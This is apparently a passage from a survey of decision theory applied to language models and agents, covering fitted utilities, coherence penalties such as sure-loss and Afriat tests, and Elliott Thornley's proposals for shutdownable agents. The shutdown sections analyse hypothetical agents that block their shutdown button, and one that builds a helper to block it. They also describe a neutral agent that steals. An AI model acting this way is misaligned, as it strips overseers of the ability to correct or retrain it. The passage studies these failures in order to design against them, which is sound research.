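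Continuity is hard to test this way because, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. A tester can only check whether a model switches its choice at some point on a grid of probabilities. Tests of the four axioms also leave out choices with unknown odds. The same Qwen model strongly preferred a known 50–50 chance to an unknown one. A pessimistic guess about the unknown chance could explain that preference. But if the model avoided the unknown bet whichever colour won, no single probability would fit its choices, and it would violate Savage's postulates.

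The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked for utilities inside the machine. Before a model prints a word or letter, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every item in its vocabulary. It then picks item i with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the logit and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. This is exactly the formula of a standard random-utility model, in which economists have to infer the utilities from choices. For open-weight models, one can read the logits directly. If "A" has a logit of 2 and "B" a logit of 1, then at a temperature of 1 the model favours A by odds of about 2.7 to 1.

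The identity holds for any text a model produces, including the next letter of a misspelled word, so it can't show that logits are values. The relevant test is whether the logits behave as values should when the menu changes. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose among assets with stated average returns and risks. The models made nearly perfectly transitive choices, rejected assets that were worse in both respects, and were all averse to risk. But moving an asset to another place in the menu could change its logit, and adding a clearly inferior third asset could change the odds between the other two. The ranking mostly stayed the same, so these changes altered the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

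Buchanan and Foster measure completeness by the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. A program that always prints "A" would get a perfect score without comparing the assets.

### A preferred outcome that doesn't motivate

In all these tests, models choose between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models would also work for the outcomes they choose. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: lives saved by religion, lives saved by nationality, animals saved by species, and government policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4 percent and a minimum of 88.9 percent.

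For a competition, each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promises of funding.

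| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome instead of low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal to effort helped in 25. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

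Zhou and Ackerman's other comparisons weaken the objection that an agent with no reason to limit its effort would do its best in both versions, since saving a few lives is still worth something. The models wrote better when the prompt appealed to effort, but even the promise of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no outcome at stake. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, which would make their writing compatible with real preferences. But the harmful outcomes came from the same kind of fictional sponsor and did affect quality, perhaps because training had taught the models to avoid such topics.

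Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' measured preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. The fitted utility function therefore summarizes only some of the models' behaviour.

### Does a utility function have to be in the head?

Many economists would not mind if a utility function were only a summary of choices. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had calculated the angles, though nobody thinks he has. Friedman held that the hypothesis should be judged only by its predictions. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this *as-if reading* of utility in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), concluding that evidence about the brain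 can't refute an economic model, because economic models don't describe the brain.

In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List replied that economists should treat beliefs and preferences as physicists treat electrons, which they believe in because their best theories need them, even though nobody sees one directly. Such states may be real without corresponding to any particular set of brain cells, and evidence other than choices may bear on them. This view allows a *procedural reading*, in which utilities are quantities the agent computes with, but doesn't require it, since a real preference need not be a stored number.

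Mazeika and colleagues offer evidence of the kind that Gul and Pesendorfer would set aside. They trained simple linear formulas, called *probes*, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted to those choices. This shows that the internal activity contains information about utility, but not that the model uses it to choose. The delivery robot's battery temperature might predict the length of its routes without affecting which ones it picks. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher would have to alter the internal activity and check whether the choices change as the utilities predict.

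Zhou and Ackerman's results present a different problem for a strict behaviourist, who can ignore the probes but not the essays, because writing is also behaviour.

### Rival representations of the same preferences

Even perfect data on preferences wouldn't single out one account of the agent. The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed this in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). Take an agent whose preferences maximize expected utility with probabilities p, and define a new measure of belief:

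b(A) = 9 × p(A) + 1.

Let b = 9p + 1, where p is a probability function. Then b runs from 1 to 10 and isn't a probability. If p(bridge open) is 0.8, then b(open) is 8.2 and b(closed) is 2.8, which add up to 11. Suppose the agent ranks options by adding up b × u − u over the states, where u is the option's utility in each state, instead of by expected utility. If taking the bridge has a utility of 1 when it is open and 0 when it is closed, it scores 8.2 − 1 = 7.2. If the ring road has a utility of 0.6 either way, it scores 4.32 + 1.08 = 5.4. These scores are nine times the expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The same holds for every option, so the two accounts imply the same preferences.

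Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function only if we assume that the agent combines probabilities and utilities by expectation. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), argue that such theorems therefore can't establish how an agent should believe or choose. An agent with coherent preferences might have beliefs that violate the laws of probability and combine them with its desires by a rule like Zynda's. One could reply that p and b describe the same belief on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. That reply is attractive if beliefs are only patterns of preference, but less convincing for a machine that stores numbers and follows a particular rule, because an engineer can check which numbers and rule it uses.

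### Every policy maximizes something

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a general proof of Adam Bales's point that any behaviour can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Shah treats outcomes as complete histories of everything the agent observes and does. For any fixed rule for acting, he assigns utility 1 to histories in which every action follows the rule, and 0 to all others. An agent that follows the rule is certain to get 1, the maximum. Even a delivery robot that twitches on the spot until its battery dies therefore maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Shah concluded that having a utility function in this sense doesn't make a system pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

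Ajayi and colleagues raise a similar worry about language models, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the view that utility representations are easy to construct. They are much harder to construct when the researcher fixes the outcomes in advance. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion ways to pick a winner from every pair. Only 3.6 million of these, about one in ten million, fit a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues fixed their descriptions before collecting answers and tested the fit on held-out pairs, so their results are substantial evidence about how models choose. Shah's construction would become relevant if someone defended the utilities against Zhou and Ackerman's findings by counting "lives saved by an essay" as a different outcome from "lives saved". With enough such distinctions, the utilities would fit any writing but no longer predict it.

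### What the axioms ask for under each reading

Under the as-if reading, the axioms constrain only the machine's outputs. For 500 outcomes, a table of 124,750 stored answers, one for each pair, could satisfy completeness and transitivity perfectly, even if it ranked the outcomes alphabetically. If the axioms are a requirement in this sense, the table meets it, which suggests that the requirement leaves out most of what people mean by rationality. The table is possible because the list of outcomes is finite. A machine that has to choose well from every possible menu faces an intractable problem however it produces its answers, as the example of the investor with fifty assets showed.

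Under the procedural reading, the axioms require a machine to compute probabilities and utilities and combine them, which the alphabetical table doesn't do. This rules out trivial compliance but may require a calculation that no machine can finish in time. Approximating the calculation can also produce cyclic choices, which the table never makes. A robot that follows the procedure as well as it can, by estimating each route's expected utility from one random simulation, may choose the bridge over the ring road, the ring road over the alley, and the alley over the bridge.

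### Prediction, control and explanation

To predict what a model will do, a designer needs to know only that it chooses as if it had the fitted utilities, provided that the tests resemble the intended use. Someone who will ask a model to pick between two investments can rely on the utilities' accuracy on held-out pairs of investments, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to those utilities. If several rankings predict better than one, the designer should use several. But Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that a designer can learn almost nothing about how hard a model will work from 94.4 percent accuracy on forced choices.

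Control requires more than a representation that fits the robot's choices, because two representations can agree on every present choice and disagree about what a repair will do. Suppose the robot refuses the bridge and takes the ring road, which is worth 0. In one account, the robot gives the bridge a 0.5 chance of being open, with utility 1 if it is open and −2 if it is closed, so the bridge is worth −0.5. In the other, it gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of being open, but utilities are multiplied by 5 when the bridge is closed and by 0.56 when it is open. The bridge is then worth 0.9 × 0.56 − 0.1 × 10, or about −0.5, and the two accounts also agree about every other choice. Savage's theorem singles out the first account only by adding the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state. The robot's choices can't show whether its inner workings follow that convention.

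Records show that the bridge is open 90 percent of the time, so the engineer changes the robot's probability to 0.9. If the first account describes how the robot works, the bridge is now worth 0.7 and the robot takes it, but if the second account does, nothing changes. The engineer therefore needs to know which quantities the robot uses. The source of GPT-4o's exchange rate between lives is uncertain in the same way. The rate could come from a value placed on nationality or from an assumption about the people in the example, and correcting one would not correct the other.

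A designer can explain why training made a model's choices more consistent without finding any utilities inside it. Training weeded out inconsistent choices, much as years of practice weeded out bad shots for Friedman's billiard player. But to explain why the model gave one particular answer, the designer has to know what produced it. A fitted utility function can show that the answer was typical, but the model could have given that answer whether it stored utilities or had learned separate habits for each kind of question.

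## Training a language model toward the axioms

Ordinary training makes a model's choices more consistent only as a side effect. The economist Andrews proposed targeting consistency directly, in a paper first circulated in February 2026 and revised in August. A developer would give a model invented choice problems, measure how far its answers violate the axioms, and either report the result as a test score or subtract it from the model's reward. This measure requires only the model's own answers, whereas most training signals depend on people rating the answers or on later events showing whether they were right.

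Andrews takes the test from *revealed preference theory* rather than from Savage's theorem, because Savage's axioms cover preferences between all conceivable acts and a developer only ever has a finite list of answers. Economists use revealed preference theory to work out what a finite record of choices must look like if some utility function could have produced it. A record passes such a test exactly when at least one function of the relevant kind fits it, so no further test of a passing record could show the model to be irrational by that standard. A model that passes a handful of separate checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, could still fail another.

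### Penalties for odds, budgets and portfolios

For probabilities, Andrews uses the largest sure loss per unit of stake, the measure that gave 0.1 for the robot with 0.6 on both "open" and "closed". The developer asks for the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of several related events, lists the possible outcomes, and has a computer find

L = max(b) min(ω) Σ(i) bᵢ × (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), where the sizes of the stakes bᵢ add up to at most 1.

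Here 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i occurs in outcome ω and 0 otherwise, and a negative stake means the bettor sells. This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar's *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock the next day, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the last for 0.2722. The payouts cancel, so the bettor gains 0.011 whatever the stock does.

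The limit on stakes matters for training. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also searches for bets that guarantee a language model a loss, but it sets no limit, so its test shows only whether the model is incoherent, not how incoherent it is. A model trained on that test would get no reward for becoming less incoherent until it was perfectly coherent.

Andrews applies a 1967 theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat to choices from budgets. Suppose a model buys deliveries for the depot with a budget of 10. In the morning, a hospital delivery costs 2 and a school delivery costs 1, and the model buys 4 for the hospital and 2 for the school, written (4, 2). In the afternoon the prices are swapped, and it buys (2, 4). Each time it spent 10 when it could have had the other bundle for 8, so the morning's choice implies that (4, 2) is better and the afternoon's implies the opposite. Afriat proved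 that a record of purchases fits some utility function that increases with the amount of each good exactly when it contains no such conflict, either between two purchases or through a longer chain of them.

His *critical cost efficiency index* measures how bad a conflict is. One counts a bundle as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the model spent, and lowers e until the conflict disappears. Here neither bundle counts as rejected once e is below 0.8, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In this case the index also measures waste, because the model could have bought the same two bundles for 16 instead of 20. The index can miss a conflict when a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one, but Andrews proves that suitably randomized prices avoid this problem with probability 1.

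In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on this index in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others, which was higher than people scored in similar experiments. Each decision involved only two goods, and the model faced relatively few budgets, so Andrews expects larger sets of problems to be more demanding.

A model could pass both tests and still fail to act on any consistent set of probabilities. To detect this, Andrews uses a theorem that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The model divides its money among tickets that each pay 1 if a particular state occurs. Suppose a ticket on "bridge open" costs 2, a ticket on "bridge closed" costs 1, and a model with 10 to spend buys 4 "open" and 2 "closed". An expected utility maximizer that never seeks risk would buy more of the more expensive ticket only if it thought "open"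 was at least twice as likely as "closed". Later the prices are reversed, and the model has 100 and buys 20 "open" and 40 "closed". The same maximizer would do this only if it thought "closed" was at least twice as likely as "open". The purchases pass the budget test because the model couldn't have afforded the later bundle the first time, but no single probability of "open" is consistent with both.

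The general condition applies to lists of comparisons in which the model holds more of one ticket than of another. In each list, every state and every round of purchases must appear as often on the larger side as on the smaller, so that the unknown probabilities cancel. Each comparison has a price ratio, which is the price of the ticket with the larger holding divided by the price of the other. The condition requires that the product of these ratios not exceed 1 for any such list. In the example, the product is 2 × 2 = 4, which violates the condition. Echenique and Saito proved that a record meets this condition exactly when it fits one probability function and one utility function with constant or diminishing returns.

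Andrews turns the condition into a penalty by multiplying the larger holding in each comparison by a fraction e and dropping the comparison if the result is no longer larger. In the example, both comparisons drop out at e = 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. He knows of no study that has tested a language model this way.

### How incoherent are current models?

Andrews and Sarkar computed sure losses for fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return, each in a separate conversation, and repeated this for 100 stock-date pairs. The average loss per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

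GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer every time to 95 percent of the repeated questions, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. When it saw all 14 questions at once, its loss fell almost to zero. Irrelevant remarks raised the loss, in some cases about tenfold. One of the worst came from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 percent. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent affected the loss. The model evidently can answer these questions coherently, but it doesn't work out the related answers unless someone asks for them together.

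Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, explains why learning to predict text wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the style of a question indicates the author with 80 percent reliability. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other. Both answers predict the text correctly, so more text of the same kind wouldn't change them. But a bettor can buy a ticket on the claim at 0.2 and sell one at 0.8, gaining 0.6 whether or not the claim is true.

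In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks to compare models' consistency with their accuracy in forecasting real events. One check requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). On questions from forecasting websites, violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles, where models that broke the rule more tended to forecast better. Paleka and colleagues concede that part of the overall pattern may exist because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

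Paleka and colleagues also measure sure losses on a scale that is more sensitive near 0 and 1 than Andrews's. If one model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and another gives 0.89 and 0.01, both totals miss 1 by 0.1. Andrews's linear program assigns both models a loss of 0.05, while the scale of Paleka and colleagues gives the first 0.010 and the second 0.057. A developer who worries about rare disasters might prefer the second scale, since giving a disaster a probability of 0.01 when it should be 0.11 is a serious mistake.

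### What happens when training targets coherence

A developer can also repair answers without retraining the model. Alina Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that one can build sure losses and money pumps from models' stated probabilities and preferences, then corrected the answers. Paleka and colleagues tried a similar correction on GPT-4o-mini. For each question, they also asked the model a related one, such as its negation, and adjusted the two answers until they were consistent. This reduced violations of the rule it enforced, but it didn't reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy.

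This is consistent with the theorem that some move toward coherence always improves accuracy, because the theorem concerns the total error over all the related answers, while a user usually wants only one of them. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to a true claim and 0.3 to its negation. Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 reduces the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.08 but raises the error on the claim itself from 0.01 to 0.04.

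Training a language model on outcomes can improve its coherence as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 from a forecasting website. They rewarded correct answers and accurate probabilities, but not consistency. On the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues, the average sure loss fell by 15 percent, from 0.031 to 0.026. The paper's main text gives 44 percent, but its table of the ten checks supports the lower figure. Violations of the rule for "and" fell by 75 percent, while violations of the rule for negation rose by 46 percent. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) had predicted that language models would be open to sure losses because they handle negation badly.

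Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate the predictions of a Bayesian model. According to Andrews, the language models applied Bayes' rule poorly before this training and dramatically better after it, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. This method requires someone to build the Bayesian model and choose its prior, whereas Andrews's penalties don't specify a prior.

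Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to answer factual questions and penalized it for sure losses on two kinds of pairs: a claim with its negation, and the same claim in two question formats. The typical loss on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. The model could avoid the penalty by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme answers that were consistent with one another but largely unrelated to the truth.

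In a second experiment, he added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth he knew. The table shows averages over ten runs for each kind of training.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | With both penalties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss, claim and negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Sure loss, two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Sure loss, chains such as "A is older than B" (never penalized) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
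| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but less coherent on the chains. Adding both penalties made it far more coherent with no loss of accuracy, and eight of the ten runs were stable. The squared-error penalty alone reduced the loss on negations to 0.118 but did not improve results on the two formats, so the gain there came from the penalty for sure losses.

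In a seven-billion-parameter model, the loss on negations fell to zero, but one run in four was barely better than chance on facts. Dragonevskiy also reports that this model was almost certain of most of its answers, so some of its coherence was only overconfidence. One researcher obtained these results with small models and questions built from templates, but they are direct evidence that a penalty for incoherence needs something else to keep the answers accurate.

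### What a perfect score leaves open

Andrews says that a model with no violations could have any prior and any utility function. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives would incur no penalty, as long as the model applied it consistently.

A model can get a perfect cost efficiency index by following a simple rule, without judging the options. If it always spends half its budget on each of two goods, it behaves as if it maximized the product of the two quantities. With a budget of 20, left shoes at 2 and right shoes at 1, it will buy five left shoes and ten right ones, leaving five right shoes without a match. A developer who rewards only the index has no reason to expect the model to make better choices than these.

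Some of these rules fail on larger sets of questions. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes any test that compares two uncertain claims at a time. But if the questions include four ranges, exactly one of which will contain the stock's return, a bettor can sell the model a ticket on each range for 0.5, collecting 2 in total and paying out only 1. The model is then certain to lose 0.25 per unit of stake. Adding questions can raise the measured loss but never lower it, so a score of zero on one set doesn't guarantee zero on a larger one.

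A developer can't include every question. The linear program is fast relative to the number of possible outcomes, but that number grows exponentially with the number of days. With four ranges a day, there are 256 outcomes over four days and about 1.1 trillion over twenty. Checking full coherence is intractable in general. Dragonevskiy therefore limits the bettor to combinations of a few claims, which keeps the check fast but misses any sure loss that takes more claims to construct. Logical inductors involve a similar compromise, since they have to withstand only efficient traders. Training on pairs improved the untrained three-claim chains in the table, but in the first experiment it had no clear effect on the rule for "and", which also involves three claims.

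The penalties also require the model to be definite. Andrews's procedure takes exactly one number per event, even when the model has little evidence, and the Echenique–Saito condition rules out a consistent preference for known odds over unknown ones. Andrews points to weaker finite-data tests that allow this preference. Dragonevskiy suggests letting a model answer with intervals, which avoid a sure loss whenever some coherent set of probabilities lies within them. For example, "0.3 to 0.6" for "open" and "0.5 to 0.8" for "closed" are acceptable because 0.4 and 0.6 lie within them and sum to 1.

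Gaps in preferences are harder to accommodate. A model that has no exchange rate between hospital and school deliveries might buy (4, 2) in the morning and (2, 4) in the afternoon without going against its preferences. The penalty of 0.2 has some basis, since the model could have made the same twelve deliveries for 4 less. But the model can avoid the penalty by adopting any fixed exchange rate, including one that gives school deliveries almost no weight. If the depot never chose a rate, training would produce one anyway, and the index would be perfect even if the depot would have rejected that rate.

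## Training agents to depart from the axioms: shutdown and deliberate gaps in preference

Penalizing a model for incoherent preferences pushes it to settle on trade-offs that nobody chose. But some researchers want agents to have no settled preference between an early shutdown and a late one. An agent that ranks every pair of outcomes also ranks these two, and it may then have a reason to interfere with its shutdown switch.

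Suppose the depot has a button that shuts the delivery robot down. If the robot leaves the button alone, there is a 0.5 probability that it will be pressed. The robot can lower that probability to 0.1 by blocking the button, or raise it to 0.9 by pressing the button itself. It expects to deliver five parcels if the button is not pressed and two if it is. On average, it delivers 3.5 parcels if it leaves the button alone, 4.7 if it blocks it, and 2.3 if it presses it. A robot that maximizes expected deliveries will therefore block the button, even though nobody designed it to value its own survival.

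### Why useful agents care about the button

In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved that the problem extends well beyond agents that count parcels. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the six conditions of Thornley's first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It likes a higher chance of something it prefers.
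- Replacing part of a lottery with something it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and reasoning backwards.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about what follows.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably block the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed, it will press the button itself.

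This matters because, by Thornley's other main result, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such preferences. That result depends on completeness. If a robot with complete preferences has no preference between a short working day with two parcels and a long one with five, it must be indifferent, so adding a sixth parcel to the long day would make it prefer the long day. Such a robot leaves the button alone only when the two days are exactly tied, which is rare. If the robot instead has a preferential gap between the two days, it may still have no preference after the sixth parcel is added.

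### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have gaps in their preferences. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that last the same time, but none between trajectories that last different times.

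Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A fixed habit of choosing later shutdown would therefore count as a preference, even if the agent never computed a ranking of the options.

The gap is also unusually wide, because no number of extra parcels makes a POST robot prefer a two-hour life to a one-hour life. The robot's earlier gap would have closed if one plan had been better for both the hospital and the school. Thornley thinks this condition is easier to train than obedience because it doesn't depend on complicated facts about what people want. He intends it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make agents want what people want and to make them averse to resisting shutdown.

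His central example works as follows, with parcels in place of his paperclips:

| | Shut down after one hour | Shut down after two hours | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 parcel (probability 0.9) | 3 parcels (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 parcels (probability 0.1) | 2 parcels (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown takes time in which the agent could have delivered one more parcel, but it makes the longer life much more likely. An ordinary agent that maximizes the expected number of parcels delivered will therefore resist. Thornley wants an agent that compares the options one column at a time. Allowing shutdown is better by one parcel in each column, so this agent allows it.

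### From random choice to neutrality

POST alone doesn't produce that agent, because it covers only choices between definite lives, and both options in the table are lotteries over lives of two lengths. Thornley extends it to lotteries by adding conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy anyway.

1. **Lotteries with no lengths in common.** Suppose the agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the other. Under POST, it then has no preference between lotteries that share no lengths.
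2. **Lotteries that share only some lengths.** Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycles. He also assumes that if it has any preference between such lotteries, it prefers an option that gives a better life in nearly every state of the world and a worse one in none. These two assumptions conflict under POST, so the agent has no preferences here either.
3. **Lotteries in real use.** A competent agent gives every length some probability. If it gave a length probability 0, no evidence could change its mind through ordinary updating. Its real choices are therefore all between lotteries that cover the same lengths, including the choice between allowing and resisting shutdown.
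4. **Costly shifts.** If the agent has no preference among several prizes, it won't pay to change their odds. Thornley imagines a wheel that awards one of five ice cream flavours. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

The conflict in step 2 appears with three equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
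| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

Each option gives a better life than the next in two of the three states, and so does F compared with A. In the remaining state, the two lives differ in length, so the agent can't compare them. If two states out of three were enough for a preference, the agent would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on to F, which it would prefer to A. With more states, Thornley can build a similar cycle for any stricter threshold short of certainty.

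The four steps imply *Neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives up anything it values just to shift probability between lengths. More exactly, if one lottery is at least as good as another given each length, and better given some length, the agent chooses it whatever probabilities the two lotteries assign to those lengths. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time, energy or computation that the agent could have spent on its goals. So some way of allowing shutdown is nearly always better by this test, and an agent that never chooses an option it likes less than another will not resist.

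Neutrality does not determine the agent's choice when one option is better for a short life and the other for a long one. For example, an agent might have to choose between earning its user $1 now and earning nothing now but $3 later if it is still running. To settle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms among lotteries of any single length, which gives it a utility function for that length. Training then has to put these functions on a common scale. To make a dollar count equally in short and long lives, for example, a developer can train the agent to be indifferent between a coin toss that gives either a short life with $1 or a long life with nothing and one that gives either a short life with nothing or a long life with $1.

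With transitivity and a weak form of independence, this yields *Neutrality+*. An ordinary maximizer and a neutral+ agent score an option X as follows:

ordinary: Σ(l) Pr(l | X) × u(X given l)

neutral+: Σ(l) u_l(X given l)

Here l runs over the possible lengths. In the investment example, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. In the shutdown example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting it scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent allows it. The agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down, even though it may know that it can.

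### How much of expected utility theory is left

Completeness fails for the set of all lotteries, because the agent can't compare a guaranteed short run with a guaranteed long one. Among lotteries that cover the same run lengths, completeness and transitivity hold, because the sum above assigns each lottery a number. If Thornley is right that a deployed agent faces only such lotteries, it encounters the gap only during training.

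But the agent pays for this with a second axiom. Take three lotteries over the robot's day:

- X: one parcel in a short life (probability 0.8) or six in a long one (0.2)
- Y: one parcel in a short life (0.2) or five in a long one (0.8)
- Z: one parcel in a long life, for certain

The robot prefers X to Y because they tie for short lives and X is better for long ones. If a coin toss replaces either lottery with Z on tails, the average for long lives becomes (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6 = 1.83 with X and (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9 = 2.78 with Y. The robot now prefers Y, which violates independence, as Thornley acknowledges. It still uses ordinary expected utility within each length, but it sums across lengths without weighting them by their probabilities.

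### What a neutral agent does wrong

Ignoring those probabilities can lose an agent's user a lot of money. Thornley describes an agent that can either earn $1 legally, with a 99 percent chance of running long enough to earn another $100, or steal $2, with a 99 percent chance of being shut down before it can earn the $100. Stealing yields $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals, and its user can expect $3 instead of $100. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let its developers shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing. They can repeat this until the agent is useful, whereas an agent that resisted shutdown might prevent them from retraining it.

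The weights on different lengths also stay fixed after training. If the depot announced that it would almost certainly close early today, a neutral+ robot with equal weights would still give up a sure parcel now for three parcels later. It would neither cause nor prevent the early closure, but it wouldn't plan for it either.

Some agents might still resist shutdown. Suppose an agent treats surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power, so it expects ten parcels in a long life after resisting and three after allowing shutdown. Resisting scores 0 for a short life plus 10 for a long one, and allowing shutdown scores 1 plus 3. Thornley replies that surviving a *feeble* attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting. In his figures, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a long life only from 10 to 10.01 percent.

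Violating independence gives the robot another way to resist shutdown. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the robot has a good afternoon, and before the toss it can build a helper that blocks the button only on good afternoons. The helper makes long lives more likely to be good ones, and in one of Thornley's cases it raises the average for long lives from 2.5 to 3.33 while leaving the average for short lives at 2. A neutral robot would build the helper if doing so used no parcels, even though it wouldn't block the button itself after the toss. With equal weights, a neutral+ robot would build any helper that subtracts less than about 0.42 parcels from every outcome. Thornley expects such schemes to take substantial resources, and he points out that a neutral agent won't spend more to hide them, which offers some reassurance if people are watching and can act in time.

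### Rewarding an agent for varying its lifespan

To train for POST, one has to reward random choice, which ordinary training tends to remove. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row without being able to tell which round it is in. In round i, a coin of value c earns it

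λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that it could collect in a life of this length. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, then in the third round a length that the agent has chosen twice before earns 0.9 times the basic reward, and a length that it has never chosen earns 1.11 times as much. The agent can't alternate on purpose because it doesn't know its history. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often and then collect as much as possible in a life of that length.

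The researchers tested this in gridworlds, which are small mazes of squares. In one, the game ends after four moves, or after eight if the agent steps on a button. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in the short game and 3 in the long one. An ideal agent would be neutral between the two lengths, so it would press the button half the time. The researchers scored *neutrality* from 0 to 1 by how random the agent's choice between the two lengths was, and *usefulness* by the share of coins it collected out of those available in a game of the length it chose. Agents trained with the new reward became useful and neutral, and they didn't need many more rounds than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins well.

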